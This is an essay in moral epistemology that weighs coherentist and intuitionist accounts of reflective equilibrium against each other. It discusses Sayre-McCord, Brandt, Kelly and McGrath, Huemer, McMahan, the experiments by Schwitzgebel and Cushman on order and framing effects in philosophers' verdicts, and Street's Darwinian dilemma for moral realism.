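Intuitionists such as Ross have an explanation of why a person may trust some of her moral judgements before she has fitted them into a system. Coherentists need a different explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Brink for the claim that moral beliefs alone are not enough, and that a person also needs second-order beliefs (beliefs about her beliefs), which must draw on theories about how reliable her moral judgements are.

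Suppose Anna believes that people judge best when they are informed, calm and without a stake in the answer, and that she met these conditions when she thought about the surgeon. These beliefs give her a reason to trust the organ verdict, including its immediate appeal. A foundationalist might say that the conditions themselves make her verdict credible. On the coherentist account, her beliefs about the conditions support the verdict, so it has not become an anchor. Sayre-McCord gives a similar example from perception. If he turns his head and finds himself believing that there is a dog at his feet, he has positive reason to trust this belief because such beliefs have proved reliable before. He did not infer it, but its justification still depends on his other beliefs.

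Sayre-McCord and Brink disagree about how far justification depends on a person's beliefs about her own beliefs. Sayre-McCord cites Brink and BonJour for a clear statement of an argument against foundationalism that starts from the basing requirement. According to this argument, to hold a belief because it is justified, a person must believe that something counts in its favour and hold it for that reason. Someone who thinks that a law is just would have to believe, for example, that self-interest had not influenced her and that she understood the law's real effects. No belief could then be foundational, because even an infallible one would need another belief to support it.

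Sayre-McCord thinks that foundationalists can and should reject this argument. A person can respond to her evidence without having any thoughts about herself as a believer. The argument also threatens a new regress, since the belief about the mark would need a further belief to justify it. He allows that once people consider how they formed their beliefs, doubts about reliability become relevant and may weaken their justification. He thinks that beliefs about reliability are an important part of a reflective person's evidence, but that not everyone needs them.

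Anna would have more difficulty finding good evidence that her moral judgements are reliable. Psychologists can check answers in arithmetic, so they can test whether calm people do better at it. To test whether calm people do better at ethics, psychologists would have to compare those people's verdicts with moral judgements that the psychologists already accept. If Anna trusts her calm verdicts because they agree with her principles, and trusts her principles because they fit her calm verdicts, her belief that calm verdicts are reliable adds little support. Daniels's independence constraint would rule out such support. She might instead reason by analogy from other subjects, but the analogy holds only if moral judgement resembles judgement in those subjects in the relevant way.

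Second-order beliefs can also count against a moral view. Sayre-McCord notes that we seem able to explain our moral convictions by psychology, upbringing and social circumstances without supposing that any of those convictions are true. If Anna comes to accept such an explanation, she has evidence against all her moral beliefs at once, however well they support one another. He regards this as a consequence of coherentism rather than an objection to it, because the theory requires moral beliefs to fit with everything else a person believes.

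### Isolation

The isolation objection is that beliefs can be coherent without being connected to anything outside them. Sayre-McCord considers a woman whose beliefs are as coherent as any coherentist could require. A neural accident or a mad scientist then makes them insensitive to her experience, so they stay exactly the same as she goes on living. Most people would say that she is no longer justified in holding them, although they are still coherent.

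Sayre-McCord's reply depends on what has gone wrong. If her senses still give her evidence and she fails to respond to it, she violates the basing requirement, because the evidence does not explain why she continues to believe what she does. A coherentist can then say that her beliefs are not justified. If the accident has cut the connection completely, so that no new evidence reaches her, Sayre-McCord accepts that she may still be justified, though she is in a sad situation. To say otherwise would be to hold her responsible for evidence she does not have.

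Sayre-McCord's reply is reasonable on whether the woman deserves criticism, but it gives no grounds for thinking that her beliefs are true or likely to be true. Of the three claims about coherence, it defends the reasonableness claim but not the evidence claim.

Moral beliefs raise a further difficulty for coherentism, because experience may constrain them less than it constrains other beliefs. A person whose senses work properly keeps forming new beliefs from experience that she did not choose and that may conflict with those she already holds. Sayre-McCord calls such beliefs cognitively spontaneous, and he uses them to explain how coherentists can give experience a proper role in justification. Moral reactions can be spontaneous too, as when someone hears about the surgeon and at once thinks the operation wrong. But nobody sees or hears wrongness, and the reaction may come more from convictions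 the person already had than from the case. Sayre-McCord calls the relevance of experience to morals "at least questionable". He also thinks that moral facts sometimes explain what we observe, as when an institution's injustice explains social unrest, but he grants that such an explanation works only for someone who already has justified beliefs about which institutions are unjust.

Narrow equilibrium is especially open to the objection. In a wide equilibrium, background theories connect a person's moral beliefs to her other beliefs, but they do not ensure that her moral beliefs respond to moral facts, if there are any. The objection therefore still applies to anyone who holds that coherence by itself is evidence of moral truth.

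### Rival systems

The alternative systems objection starts from the fact that many incompatible sets of beliefs are coherent. For any coherent set a person holds, another is at least as coherent. If coherence were a reason to think one set true, it would be an equally good reason to think its rivals true. It also seems that most coherent sets must be false, since they contradict one another, which gives each of us a reason to suspect our own.

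Sayre-McCord answers by granting that the mere coherence of a set of beliefs is no reason to think them true. He distinguishes what it is for a belief to be justified from what justifies it, and compares coherentism with the theory that a rational choice is one that maximises a person's expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Someone takes an umbrella because it looks like rain and she doesn't want to get wet. The fact that this maximises her expected utility summarises how those reasons add up, and isn't a further reason to take the umbrella. In the same way, Anna's reason for thinking that the surgeon may not operate is that he would be injuring one person to aid others. The coherence of her beliefs measures how well such reasons support her verdict, so she should not cite it as an extra reason.

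This explains why she need not switch to Ben's view when she learns that it is more coherent than hers. Sayre-McCord gives a similar example in defence of his own view. He imagines believing that happiness matters and often determines what to do, but also that wilful murder is always wrong and a sadist's pleasures are worthless. He has no alternative to the utilitarian's single principle, which covers everything. The utilitarian's success in explaining the beliefs they share gives him some evidence for utilitarianism, but he may still reject it if his other beliefs count more heavily against it.

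Critics suspect that this favours whatever a person already believes. Sayre-McCord replies that nobody can weigh evidence without relying on some beliefs, but that any of these beliefs can be revised. A scientist may at first be justified in dismissing a few odd results as errors because they conflict with a well-supported theory. If the odd results keep accumulating, she may eventually be justified in accepting them and abandoning the theory.

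But Ben can also say that his reasons are facts about the surgeon's case as he sees them, and that Anna's system is coherent but mistaken. Sayre-McCord acknowledges that if a person had started with different beliefs, she might justifiably have rejected the ones she now justifiably accepts. He says coherentism is committed to relativism about justification, though not about truth. This answers the charge that coherentists must treat all coherent systems as true. But a realist who accepts it must still say that Anna and Ben are both justified, that at least one of them is wrong about the surgeon, and that the coherence of their beliefs does not show which.

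The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that people who reach different equilibria can continue the argument by tracing where they diverged. Anna and Ben could ask whether they began with different judgements, whether one of them considered a principle that the other missed, and whether either now regrets an adjustment. Often this would give one of them a reason to change. If both remain content with every step, Scanlon would accept that two conflicting views can be equally justified, which he calls pluralism rather than relativism. The name makes little difference to the evidence claim. In Freivogel's simulations, the agents reached many different full equilibria without making any mistakes, so retracing their steps would not have revealed an error.

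Widening the equilibrium reduces the number of rivals, since each must fit with more beliefs. But the objection still applies to coherentism wherever more than one wide equilibrium is possible.

### Confidence and credibility

In reflective equilibrium, a person starts with moral judgements she is confident of, and the theorist treats her confidence as giving those judgements some weight as evidence. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's confidence in a moral belief corresponds to its credibility. She can be confident of a belief without there being any reason to think it is true. If the starting judgements have no credibility, making them agree with one another may produce only what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "coherent fiction". Brandt concluded that reflective equilibrium can justify beliefs only if some of the starting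 beliefs have credibility that does not come from coherence.

Scanlon's defence focuses on what a person does with her starting judgements rather than on the judgements themselves. She identifies them, learns more about them and may modify them as she considers principles that would explain them. The encyclopedia compares her with someone who has not followed the method, whose judgements cover only a few cases, contradict one another and have never been exposed to serious argument. His views are typically less credible than hers.

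Reflection usually seems to improve a person's moral beliefs, because removing contradictions gets rid of some errors and considering arguments gets rid of others. But it doesn't follow that the improved beliefs are justified. The encyclopedia suggests that Brandt's objection is really directed at narrow equilibrium, where reflection changes little. This is true of his complaint that the method merely tidies up prejudices. His demand for initial credibility is harder to limit to narrow equilibrium, because even in a wide equilibrium, principles and theories have influence only if the person's own judgements favour them.

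Sayre-McCord agrees with much of what Brandt says. In his view, the bare fact that someone believes something is no reason at all to think it true. When Anna argues from the riot verdict, her evidence is that framing an innocent man is wrong, not that she is confident it is wrong. But Sayre-McCord denies that a belief needs any credibility of its own before it can support others. Whether Brandt's objection succeeds against coherentism therefore depends on the step from permissive to positive justification.

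### A duty to kill at random

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made the same worry more vivid in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine someone whose considered judgements include the belief that one is morally required to kill people at random from time to time. Working from the account that Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, give of their case, one can set out the argument in steps:

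1. If reflective equilibrium is enough for justification, anyone who follows the method faultlessly ends with beliefs that are reasonable to hold.
2. The tests for a considered judgement concern how the person makes it. They do not require her to have any good reason for it.
3. So the belief in a duty to kill at random could be a considered judgement.
4. The process of adjustment aims at coherence, and a person can reach coherence by keeping this belief and changing whatever conflicts with it.
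5. So someone could follow the method faultlessly and still believe that she ought to kill at random.
6. That belief would not be reasonable.
7. So reflective equilibrium is not enough for justification.

A defender of reflective equilibrium might object that this blames the method for the beliefs it starts from. Modus ponens lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". When someone uses it to draw an absurd conclusion from absurd premises, we blame the premises, not the rule. Kelly and McGrath deny that this excuse works for reflective equilibrium, which they compare with the methods of science. If someone begins studying fruit flies with baseless assumptions about them, applying the best scientific methods correctly will lead her to correct or abandon those assumptions. Modus ponens governs a single inference, and nobody claims that it is a complete guide to what to believe. Defenders of reflective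 equilibrium do claim something like this for their method, which Scanlon has called the only defensible one.

The obvious way to repair reflective equilibrium is to admit only starting judgements that already have some positive support. Kelly and McGrath think that making this repair means accepting that the method is not enough by itself, because the support would have to come from something else. In their view, the interesting work in moral epistemology would then be to find out what makes some starting judgements more reasonable than others. Scanlon would reject the repair because, as he understands the method, no class of judgements can be treated in advance as justified on some other basis.

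Rechnitzer and Schmidt focus on the claim that a belief in random killing could survive. They think Kelly and McGrath treat the final theory as little more than an expression of the starting judgements. To reach a wide equilibrium, a person must also consider the views of people she regards as equals or experts, and she cannot simply choose to ignore how strong her other commitments are or how they connect. A belief in random killing conflicts with many of these commitments, including any belief in human rights or in some version of the Golden Rule. To save it, she would have to make one exception after another, each making her system less unified. Rechnitzer and Schmidt also doubt that the belief would count as a considered judgement, since its holder might not accept that others may kill her at random.

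They draw on Daniels's 1979 discussion of the judgement that it is wrong to inflict pain gratuitously. He allowed that we could revise even this judgement, but to imagine doing so we would have to imagine a vastly different wide equilibrium that we still found much more acceptable than our own, and perhaps people quite unlike any we know. The judgement is secure because so much else depends on it. Daniels therefore doesn't need to call it self-evident to explain why we hardly ever revise it.

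These replies show that an ordinary person who acquired a belief in a duty to kill at random would almost certainly lose it on reflection. Rechnitzer and Schmidt acknowledge relying on an empirical assumption about the moral commitments people actually have. But Kelly and McGrath's argument requires only a possible person, who could also have unusual beliefs about human rights and the Golden Rule. For her, the duty to kill at random could be as secure as the wrongness of gratuitous pain is for Daniels, and for the same reason. The argument about random killing then becomes a version of the alternative systems objection, and widening the equilibrium does not answer it.

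A coherentist can instead accept that such a person would be justified, as Rechnitzer and Schmidt do. They say that if the belief survived in an adequately wide equilibrium, it would be reasonable for her to hold it, and she could explain why it had misleadingly seemed absurd at first. They point out that some principles of modern physics also seem absurd at first. Other people would remain free to reach their own equilibrium and act on it. Sayre-McCord says much the same about people who might, at least in principle, grow up somewhere so distorted that their evidence supports repugnant views. He thinks they would be epistemically justified, though morally the worse for their beliefs. But he suspects that many people with abhorrent views have plenty of evidence against them. To the extent that they hold those views out of prejudice, fear or self-interest, they are not justified.

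Whether this answer is acceptable depends on what justification is for. If it concerns whether a person has used her available evidence well, the answer is defensible, and we already say similar things about people who have been thoroughly deceived. If a justified moral belief must also have some connection with what is really right or wrong, the random killer is a counterexample to coherentism.

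Scanlon can avoid both the counterexample and the admission that the killer is justified. He says that even if we accept that someone is well informed and has searched for equilibrium conscientiously, we need not conclude that she is justified in accepting the principles she arrives at. We can judge her starting judgements and her adjustments to be bad. This reply protects reflective equilibrium as a method but gives up the first step of the argument, the idea that following the method faultlessly is enough. A philosopher who replies this way does not disagree with Kelly and McGrath's conclusion, and no longer defends the view that coherence alone justifies moral beliefs.

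Rechnitzer and Schmidt still want to say that the method is enough. Yet they also argue that it is hard to imagine a case for random killing whose premises all have "initial credibility". Elsewhere they allow that a commitment with minimal credibility of its own may be "nothing more than a hunch". If a hunch is enough, Kelly and McGrath can give their killer as many hunches as her argument needs. If it isn't, some judgements must be more credible than others before the process begins, and Rechnitzer and Schmidt need to explain why.

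## How intuitions could support moral beliefs, and how reliable they are

If some moral judgements are more credible than others before a person starts fitting them together, something must make them so. Most philosophers who accept that there is such a difference attribute it to intuition, but they disagree about what an intuition is, how it could support a belief and how often it misleads people. Bedke's (2026) Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Intuitionism in Ethics*, reports that most recent intuitionists have moved away from the notion of self-evidence, which was central to classical intuitionism.

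### Self-evidence

Ross listed seven basic duties: to keep promises, repair wrongs one has done, show gratitude, be just, do good to others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. Each holds unless a weightier duty overrides it, and Ross thought each was as self-evident as a mathematical axiom. The American philosopher Robert Audi has since tightened the definition of self-evidence. He keeps the condition that adequately understanding a self-evident proposition is enough to justify believing it, but adds that the proposition must be true and that anyone who believes it because of that understanding knows it.

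Self-evident propositions need not be obvious. One of Audi's examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild. Most people have to think before they see how this could happen, for instance if she carries a child for her daughter. A person's understanding of a self-evident proposition supports her belief in it directly, without any inference from the fact that she understands it, so the regress of reasons can stop there.

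Audi argues that understanding a moral claim can be a reason to believe it because some concepts contain others. The concept of a vixen contains the concept of being female, so anyone who grasps it can see that vixens are female. He thinks something similar is true of the claim that there is a moral reason not to burn a person with a red-hot poker, because it would cause excruciating pain. Bedke objects that somebody could have full command of the relevant concepts, reflect carefully and still deny a moral principle. She might be wrong, but her mistake would not be like denying that vixens are female. He also cites an example from Sarah McGrath. Most people find it obvious that encouraging children to smoke is wrong, yet someone who had never heard that smoking is harmful could understand this claim perfectly and have no justification for believing it.

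Audi's definition of self-evidence covers only truths, so nothing can show that a self-evident proposition is false. Evidence can show only that a proposition was never self-evident, or that someone has not properly understood it. Sidgwick warned that people easily mistake impulses, vague sentiments and familiar opinions for self-evident truths. Ross thought that some moral truths become evident only to people who have reached a certain maturity.

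Coherence matters more on this account than the comparison with axioms suggests. In the surgeon's case, the duty to do good counts in favour of operating and the duty not to harm counts against it. Ross held that the right verdict in such a conflict is not self-evident and does not follow from the duties, so a person has to use her judgement. So for Ross the duty not to harm is an anchor, but the organ verdict is not. H. A. Prichard and some other intuitionists accepted that verdicts on particular cases can be self-evident. On Ross's view, Anna could still defend the organ verdict by comparing it with her verdicts on other cases in which the same duties conflict. She could even find further support for the duties themselves, because there can be an argument for a proposition that doesn't need one.

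### Seemings

A straight stick half under water looks bent, even to someone who knows it is straight. Many recent intuitionists think that moral intuitions are appearances like this, though intellectual rather than visual. When Anna considers the surgeon, operating seems wrong to her, and her judgement rests on this appearance. Bedke thinks it plausible that many act utilitarians have the same intuition but don't believe it, because they have persuaded themselves that their theory is true.

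The American philosopher Michael Huemer defends phenomenal conservatism, a principle that explains how such appearances could support beliefs. He holds that if something seems true to a person and she believes it for that reason, her belief has some justification, which other evidence can defeat. The appearance itself is neither justified nor unjustified, so it makes no sense to ask for its justification, and the regress again stops.

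Huemer's principle, phenomenal conservatism, avoids the dilemma that Sayre-McCord posed for foundationalists. Sayre-McCord found it implausible that an evil demon's victim is less justified than anyone else just because her beliefs have the wrong causes. Huemer can agree, because his principle doesn't refer to causes. But for the same reason, it doesn't connect appearances with moral facts. Some philosophers therefore add that a belief must come from a reliable process, which brings back Sayre-McCord's dilemma. Without this addition, phenomenal conservatism explains why it may be reasonable to rely on moral intuitions, but not why they would be a sign of truth.

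The principle is also very permissive. If it seems to Kelly and McGrath's imaginary killer that she must kill people at random, she starts with some justification for believing it. Huemer could reply that her other intuitions will defeat this one. Rechnitzer and Schmidt made much the same reply on behalf of reflective equilibrium. Both replies have the same weakness, because a killer whose other intuitions were just as strange would have none that could defeat the intuition that she must kill.

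An appearance can be defeated by a stronger opposing intuition, by a theory that explains the person's other intuitions, or by evidence that something has distorted it. Coherence therefore determines much of what a person ends up believing, although the appearances she starts from already have some support. Huemer distrusts intuitions that culture, evolution, self-interest or strong emotion may have shaped, and he thinks that abstract intuitions tend to overgeneralise. He trusts formal intuitions more, such as the intuition that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Anna and Ben could both accept this principle and still disagree about the surgeon.

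### Authority that inquiry tests

In *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics*, Jeff McMahan treats intuitions as judgements rather than appearances. He calls an intuition spontaneous if the person does not infer it from her other beliefs, even if she needs a long time to take in the details of the case. He rejects the old view that intuition is a special faculty that perceives moral reality and cannot err. He claims only that some intuitions have presumptive authority, so that moral inquiry may start from them.

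McMahan argues partly by comparing moral theories with physics. People accept physics over common sense because physical theories explain and predict so much and give us control over nature. No moral theory has comparable support, and philosophers do not agree about what would support one. So a person who finds an intuition compelling seldom has to give it up when a moral theory conflicts with it. This shows that intuitions can compete with theories, but both might be unreliable, and McMahan accepts that he needs to say something more positive about intuitions.

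McMahan thinks intuitions express deeper values. Someone who finds it wrong to torture a cat for fun might defend this judgement with the principle that it is wrong to cause suffering without good reason. In McMahan's view, when she searches for such a principle, she is trying to state something she already believes without being fully aware of it. He compares this with grammar, where speakers follow rules they would find hard to formulate. He thinks we discover moral principles through intuitions about cases, but the principles justify the intuitions, not the other way round.

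An intuition loses its authority if it turns out to come from a tainted source, such as a religion the person has since rejected, or the self-interest that made slavery seem acceptable to slave owners. Coherence helps people expose such intuitions and find their deeper principles. But one of McMahan's objections to coherentism is that it makes every belief expendable for the sake of a better system, whereas people cannot give up some moral beliefs on those grounds. He suspects that in some areas, such as the ethics of causing new people to exist, we could achieve coherence only by rejecting something true. Since truths cannot contradict one another, this is best understood as a doubt about whether moral truth is unified, rather than a defence of inconsistency.

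McMahan's account is weak at a crucial point. People's inability to give up a belief is a fact about them, and Brandt's objection that confidence is not credibility applies to it. McMahan also admits that the principles philosophers have proposed to explain the difference between killing and letting die are much less plausible than the verdicts themselves. He suggests that there may be deeper principles nobody has found yet. Until somebody finds them, it is hard to see how they could justify anyone's belief in the organ verdict.

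### Reflective equilibrium with fallible foundations

McMahan thinks reflective equilibrium is the best method of moral inquiry and sees no need to interpret it in coherentist terms. On the mixed reading, some judgements or principles have support of their own, and the process of adjustment determines which of them survive and how much further support they gain. The usual model is perception. All knowledge of the physical world might ultimately rest on sense perception even though some perceptions are illusions, which we discover by comparing perceptions with one another and with our theories. Bedke describes moral inquiry in the same way, with seemings in place of perceptions.

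On the mixed reading, Anna takes the same steps as on the coherentist reading, but they justify her for a different reason. Huemer would say that the organ verdict and her verdict about framing an innocent man each start with some support because they seem true, and that the injury principle gains support by explaining both. In McMahan's version, the verdicts are evidence of what her deeper principles are, and the principles justify the verdicts. A coherentist would say that verdicts and principles have no support until they are connected. The difference matters most for an invented system that fits together perfectly but in which nothing seems true to anyone. A coherentist has to explain why nobody is justified in believing it, whereas on the mixed reading it had no support to begin with.

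Sidgwick's tests show how coherence, or at least consistency, can discipline anchors without creating them. He wanted to know which apparently self-evident propositions deserve the most trust, and he set four conditions:

1. The proposition is clear and precise.
2. Careful reflection confirms that it is self-evident.
3. It is consistent with the other propositions that the person takes to be self-evident.
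4. Other people, or at least experts, do not generally deny it.

The organ verdict, the trolley verdict and the numbers principle might each pass the first two tests, but together they fail the third. At least one of them must therefore be less trustworthy than it seems. The third test does not show which one, because Anna and Ben can each pass it by dropping a different judgement. Passing it also gives no support to a proposition that had none before, since the test only rules out some of the candidates that the other tests supply.

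The propositions that passed Sidgwick's tests, in his view, included the claims that one person's good matters as much as any other's and that a rational person is bound to aim at the general good. He built a form of utilitarianism on them. Ross reflected just as carefully and concluded that there are several independent duties that can outweigh the general good. Each list may be consistent, in which case the third test gives no reason to prefer either. By the fourth test, the disagreement between the two men is a reason to doubt both lists.

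### What changes philosophers' verdicts

Intuitions that serve as anchors should not depend on morally irrelevant factors, such as the order in which a person considers two cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases influenced philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, looked for conditions under which the effect would shrink. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

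Each participant read two cases about a runaway boxcar heading for five people. One was Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. The order of the two cases was random. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The table shows the average ratings for philosophers and non-philosophers combined. The last column gives the difference in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary.

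| Case | Average when it came first | Average when it came second | Size of the order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

People who had just considered Push or Drop tended to rate Switch more like that case. When Switch came first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Philosophers were not detectably less affected by the order than other participants, although the study was large enough to detect even a small difference. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, but the difference may be due to chance.

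Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of wording, using a problem made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. In one version, Programme A will save 200 of them, while Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. The other version describes the same options in terms of how many people would die. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of people saved, and 79% when they were described in terms of deaths. The figures for non-philosophers were 43% and 83%. Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, the gap of 47 percentage points suggests that at least about half of the philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the other version.

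Reflection did not reduce these effects either. The researchers asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but order and wording influenced them just as much. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they knew such cases well, were experts on them or had held a stable opinion beforehand.

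People might have a good reason to respond to the wording. They could read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "600 will die" as "at least 600 will die". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect regardless of when a scenario appeared. But people's second answers moved towards the answers of others who had seen the opposite wording first.

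The order in which people read cases may also affect which principles they accept. In the 2012 study, philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect was 62% after one order of cases and 46% after the other. This result did not recur in 2015 (59% and 62%), but philosophers who had read Drop were more likely than those who had read Push to say that it is morally better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way (32% against 22%). If people choose principles to fit verdicts that depended on the order of the cases, their beliefs will be coherent and the effect of the order will be harder to notice. The evidence that this happens is mixed, but if it does, it affects reflective equilibrium directly.

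Later work has mostly supported the main finding. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that other researchers have confirmed the results about philosophers, and Bedke cites 2022 studies by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann that found some framing effects in both philosophers and non-philosophers. The evidence on other biases is less clear. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions*, found that philosophers' verdicts depended on whether the question described them or someone else as the person acting. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say that a second study by Tobia and other colleagues replicated this result, but Bedke lists the same study, along with Horvath and Wiegmann's, as a failure to replicate it.

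Walter Sinnott-Armstrong concludes from results of this kind that any moral intuition has a large probability of error, and that nobody should rely on one without first confirming it. Bedke thinks this goes too far. The experiments record people's judgements, which may differ from what seems true to them. A shift on a seven-point scale may reflect a change in how bad an act looks without a change in the verdict. A few much-discussed cases do not represent all intuitions, and people do not give up on other kinds of judgement just because framing can affect them. The experiments also concern what a person should do overall, whereas the duties Ross called self-evident are general ones, such as the duty not to harm.

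His point about the scale is weaker for Switch than for the other cases, because the average rating for Switch moved from the good side of the midpoint to the bad side when the order changed, while Push stayed well on the bad side in either order. So the results count most against the verdict that one may turn the trolley, which Thomson eventually gave up for other reasons, and much less against the verdict that one may not push a man to his death. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not test the organ verdict.

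But suppose Sinnott-Armstrong is right that intuitions need checking. He infers that a moral belief that passes the check is justified by inference, and so no longer rests on intuition alone. Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow disagree. They say that a doubt about distortion suspends the intuition's support, and that removing the doubt restores it. If Anna learns that people give the same verdict on the organ case whatever the order of the cases, this can remove her doubt without becoming her reason for thinking the operation wrong.

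### Brain scans and the case against some intuitions

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer has long distrusted moral intuitions about particular cases. In 1974 he suggested that they might all come from discarded religions, warped views of sex or customs that once helped groups to survive. If so, he wrote, "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments". He later found scientific support for this suspicion in the work of Joshua Greene, an American philosopher and psychologist.

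Greene scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. As Bedke describes the results, brain regions associated with emotion were more active in people who judged that one may not push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley. Regions associated with deliberation were more active in people who gave the utilitarian answer. In another experiment, doing a distracting mental task at the same time slowed people's utilitarian answers but not their other answers.

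Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, argues that if our moral intuitions are the "biological residue" of evolution, it is unclear why they should have any authority. His argument, combined with Greene's, runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man, because harming someone at close quarters sets off a fast emotional reaction.
2. People have this reaction because it helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, not because it responds to moral truth.
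3. It makes no moral difference whether one kills a person by pushing him or by throwing a switch.
4. An intuition that has such an origin, or responds to a morally irrelevant difference, is not evidence about right and wrong.
5. So a conflict with intuitions of this kind is no objection to a moral theory such as utilitarianism.

The debunker wants to discredit the intuitions that count against utilitarianism but not others, and for this he needs the third step. No brain scan could establish that the difference between pushing and switching is morally irrelevant. Bedke, drawing on the American philosopher Selim Berker, says that this claim must itself come from intuition, so the debunker relies on the kind of evidence he is attacking. The debunker could fairly reply that he relies only on intuitions that survive scrutiny, but he would then be accepting that some intuitions are evidence, and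 the dispute would be about which ones. Ben's conviction that five deaths are worse than one may also be an intuition with an evolutionary history.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's ratings help test the first step. Push and Drop both use a person's body to stop the boxcar, but only Push involves touching him. Push averaged 5.3, Drop 4.5 and Switch 3.7, so physical contact seems to account for about half of the difference between Push and Switch. The rest might reflect the distinction between using a person and harming him as a side effect. Many philosophers consider that distinction morally relevant, and a critic who dismisses reactions to physical contact would need a separate argument to dismiss it.

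Another reply is that the psychologists and the intuitionists mean different things by "intuition". Jonathan Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund define a moral intuition as a sudden feeling of liking or disliking something, whereas Audi and Huemer mean an intellectual state in which a proposition seems true. Emotion need not discredit an intuition either. Antti Kauppinen holds that some moral emotions are themselves appearances, so that when we feel indignant at an act, it appears unjust to us, much as an apple appears green when we see it.

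People also invent reasons for their reactions. Greene describes an experiment in which shoppers chose among identical pairs of tights. They tended to prefer those on the right but said they chose them for the quality of the knit. Greene suspects that some moral principles are rationalisations of the same kind. Nearly all of McMahan's students accept the trolley verdict and the organ verdict, yet they usually cannot explain the difference. McMahan takes this as evidence of an underlying principle that works like a rule of grammar, while Greene would suspect that they are reacting without any principle. A principle that fits the verdicts would not settle the matter, since a good rationalisation would fit them too. It would help if the principle also correctly predicted people's verdicts on new cases, but that would only explain their judgements, not show that the principle is true.

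### The evolutionary argument against realism

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes a more general argument. The American philosopher Sharon Street asks what relation there could be between natural selection and the evaluative truths that realists believe in, which hold independently of anyone's attitudes. Her argument covers all judgements about value and reasons, including moral ones:

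1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgements people make.
2. A realist must say either that this influence had no relation to the independent evaluative truths, or that it had some.
3. If it had none, selection pushed our judgements in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and most of them are probably mistaken, barring an extraordinary coincidence.
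4. Reflection cannot correct this, because we can test evaluative judgements only against other evaluative judgements, which selection has also influenced.
5. If there was a relation, selection must have favoured those of our ancestors who could recognise evaluative truths.
6. But there is a better scientific explanation of our judgements, and it makes no use of such truths.
7. So realists have no acceptable account of how natural selection is related to evaluative truth.

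In support of the first step, Street points out that people in very different cultures think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that favours should be returned. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. On her account, selection shaped tendencies more basic than judgements, such as a felt pull towards protecting one's young, and these influenced people's moral judgements. She does not claim that genes fix particular judgements. She calls the evolutionary details speculative and makes her conclusion conditional on something like them being true.

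The better explanation in the sixth step is that evaluative judgements linked our ancestors' circumstances to useful responses. The judgement that we should help those who have helped us promoted survival through the behaviour it produced, whether or not it was true, much as the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface did. Street thinks this account is clearer than the realist's and requires fewer assumptions. A predator can eat an animal that fails to notice it, but it is unclear how failing to notice an independent moral truth would do any harm. Her account also explains why people tend to make judgements that many reject on reflection, such as that we should favour members of our own group. A realist can hardly explain these judgements by saying that they are true.

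The fourth step matters most to the dispute over coherence. Street compares reflection to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. If she is right, a realist cannot treat the coherence of our moral beliefs as a sign of their truth. But intuitive anchors would not help the realist either, because selection has influenced intuitions too. Bedke similarly says that such arguments are not a special problem for intuitionists.

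Street gives up realism rather than our moral judgements, and holds that evaluative truth depends on our attitudes. Realists have challenged almost every step of her argument. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts all fail, and that a realist can therefore reject the sixth step. A 2011 Harvard seminar handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma*, sets out the common reply that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, which is much harder to give up.

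Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers a single normative claim. He argues that one of the two options Street leaves to realists is tenable if the claim is true and the other is tenable if it is false, so Street gives them nothing new to worry about. This strategy works only if realists may rely on assumptions about what is valuable when they ask whether evolution has misled us. Street likens natural selection to wind and tides acting on a boat bound for Bermuda. A sailor can tell how far she has drifted because she knows where Bermuda is, but nobody can locate moral truth without making moral judgements. The realist may reply that nobody can check the senses without using them either. Street can answer that evolution explains well why it was useful to perceive fires and predators accurately, but that there is no comparable explanation of why it was useful to grasp independent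 moral truths.

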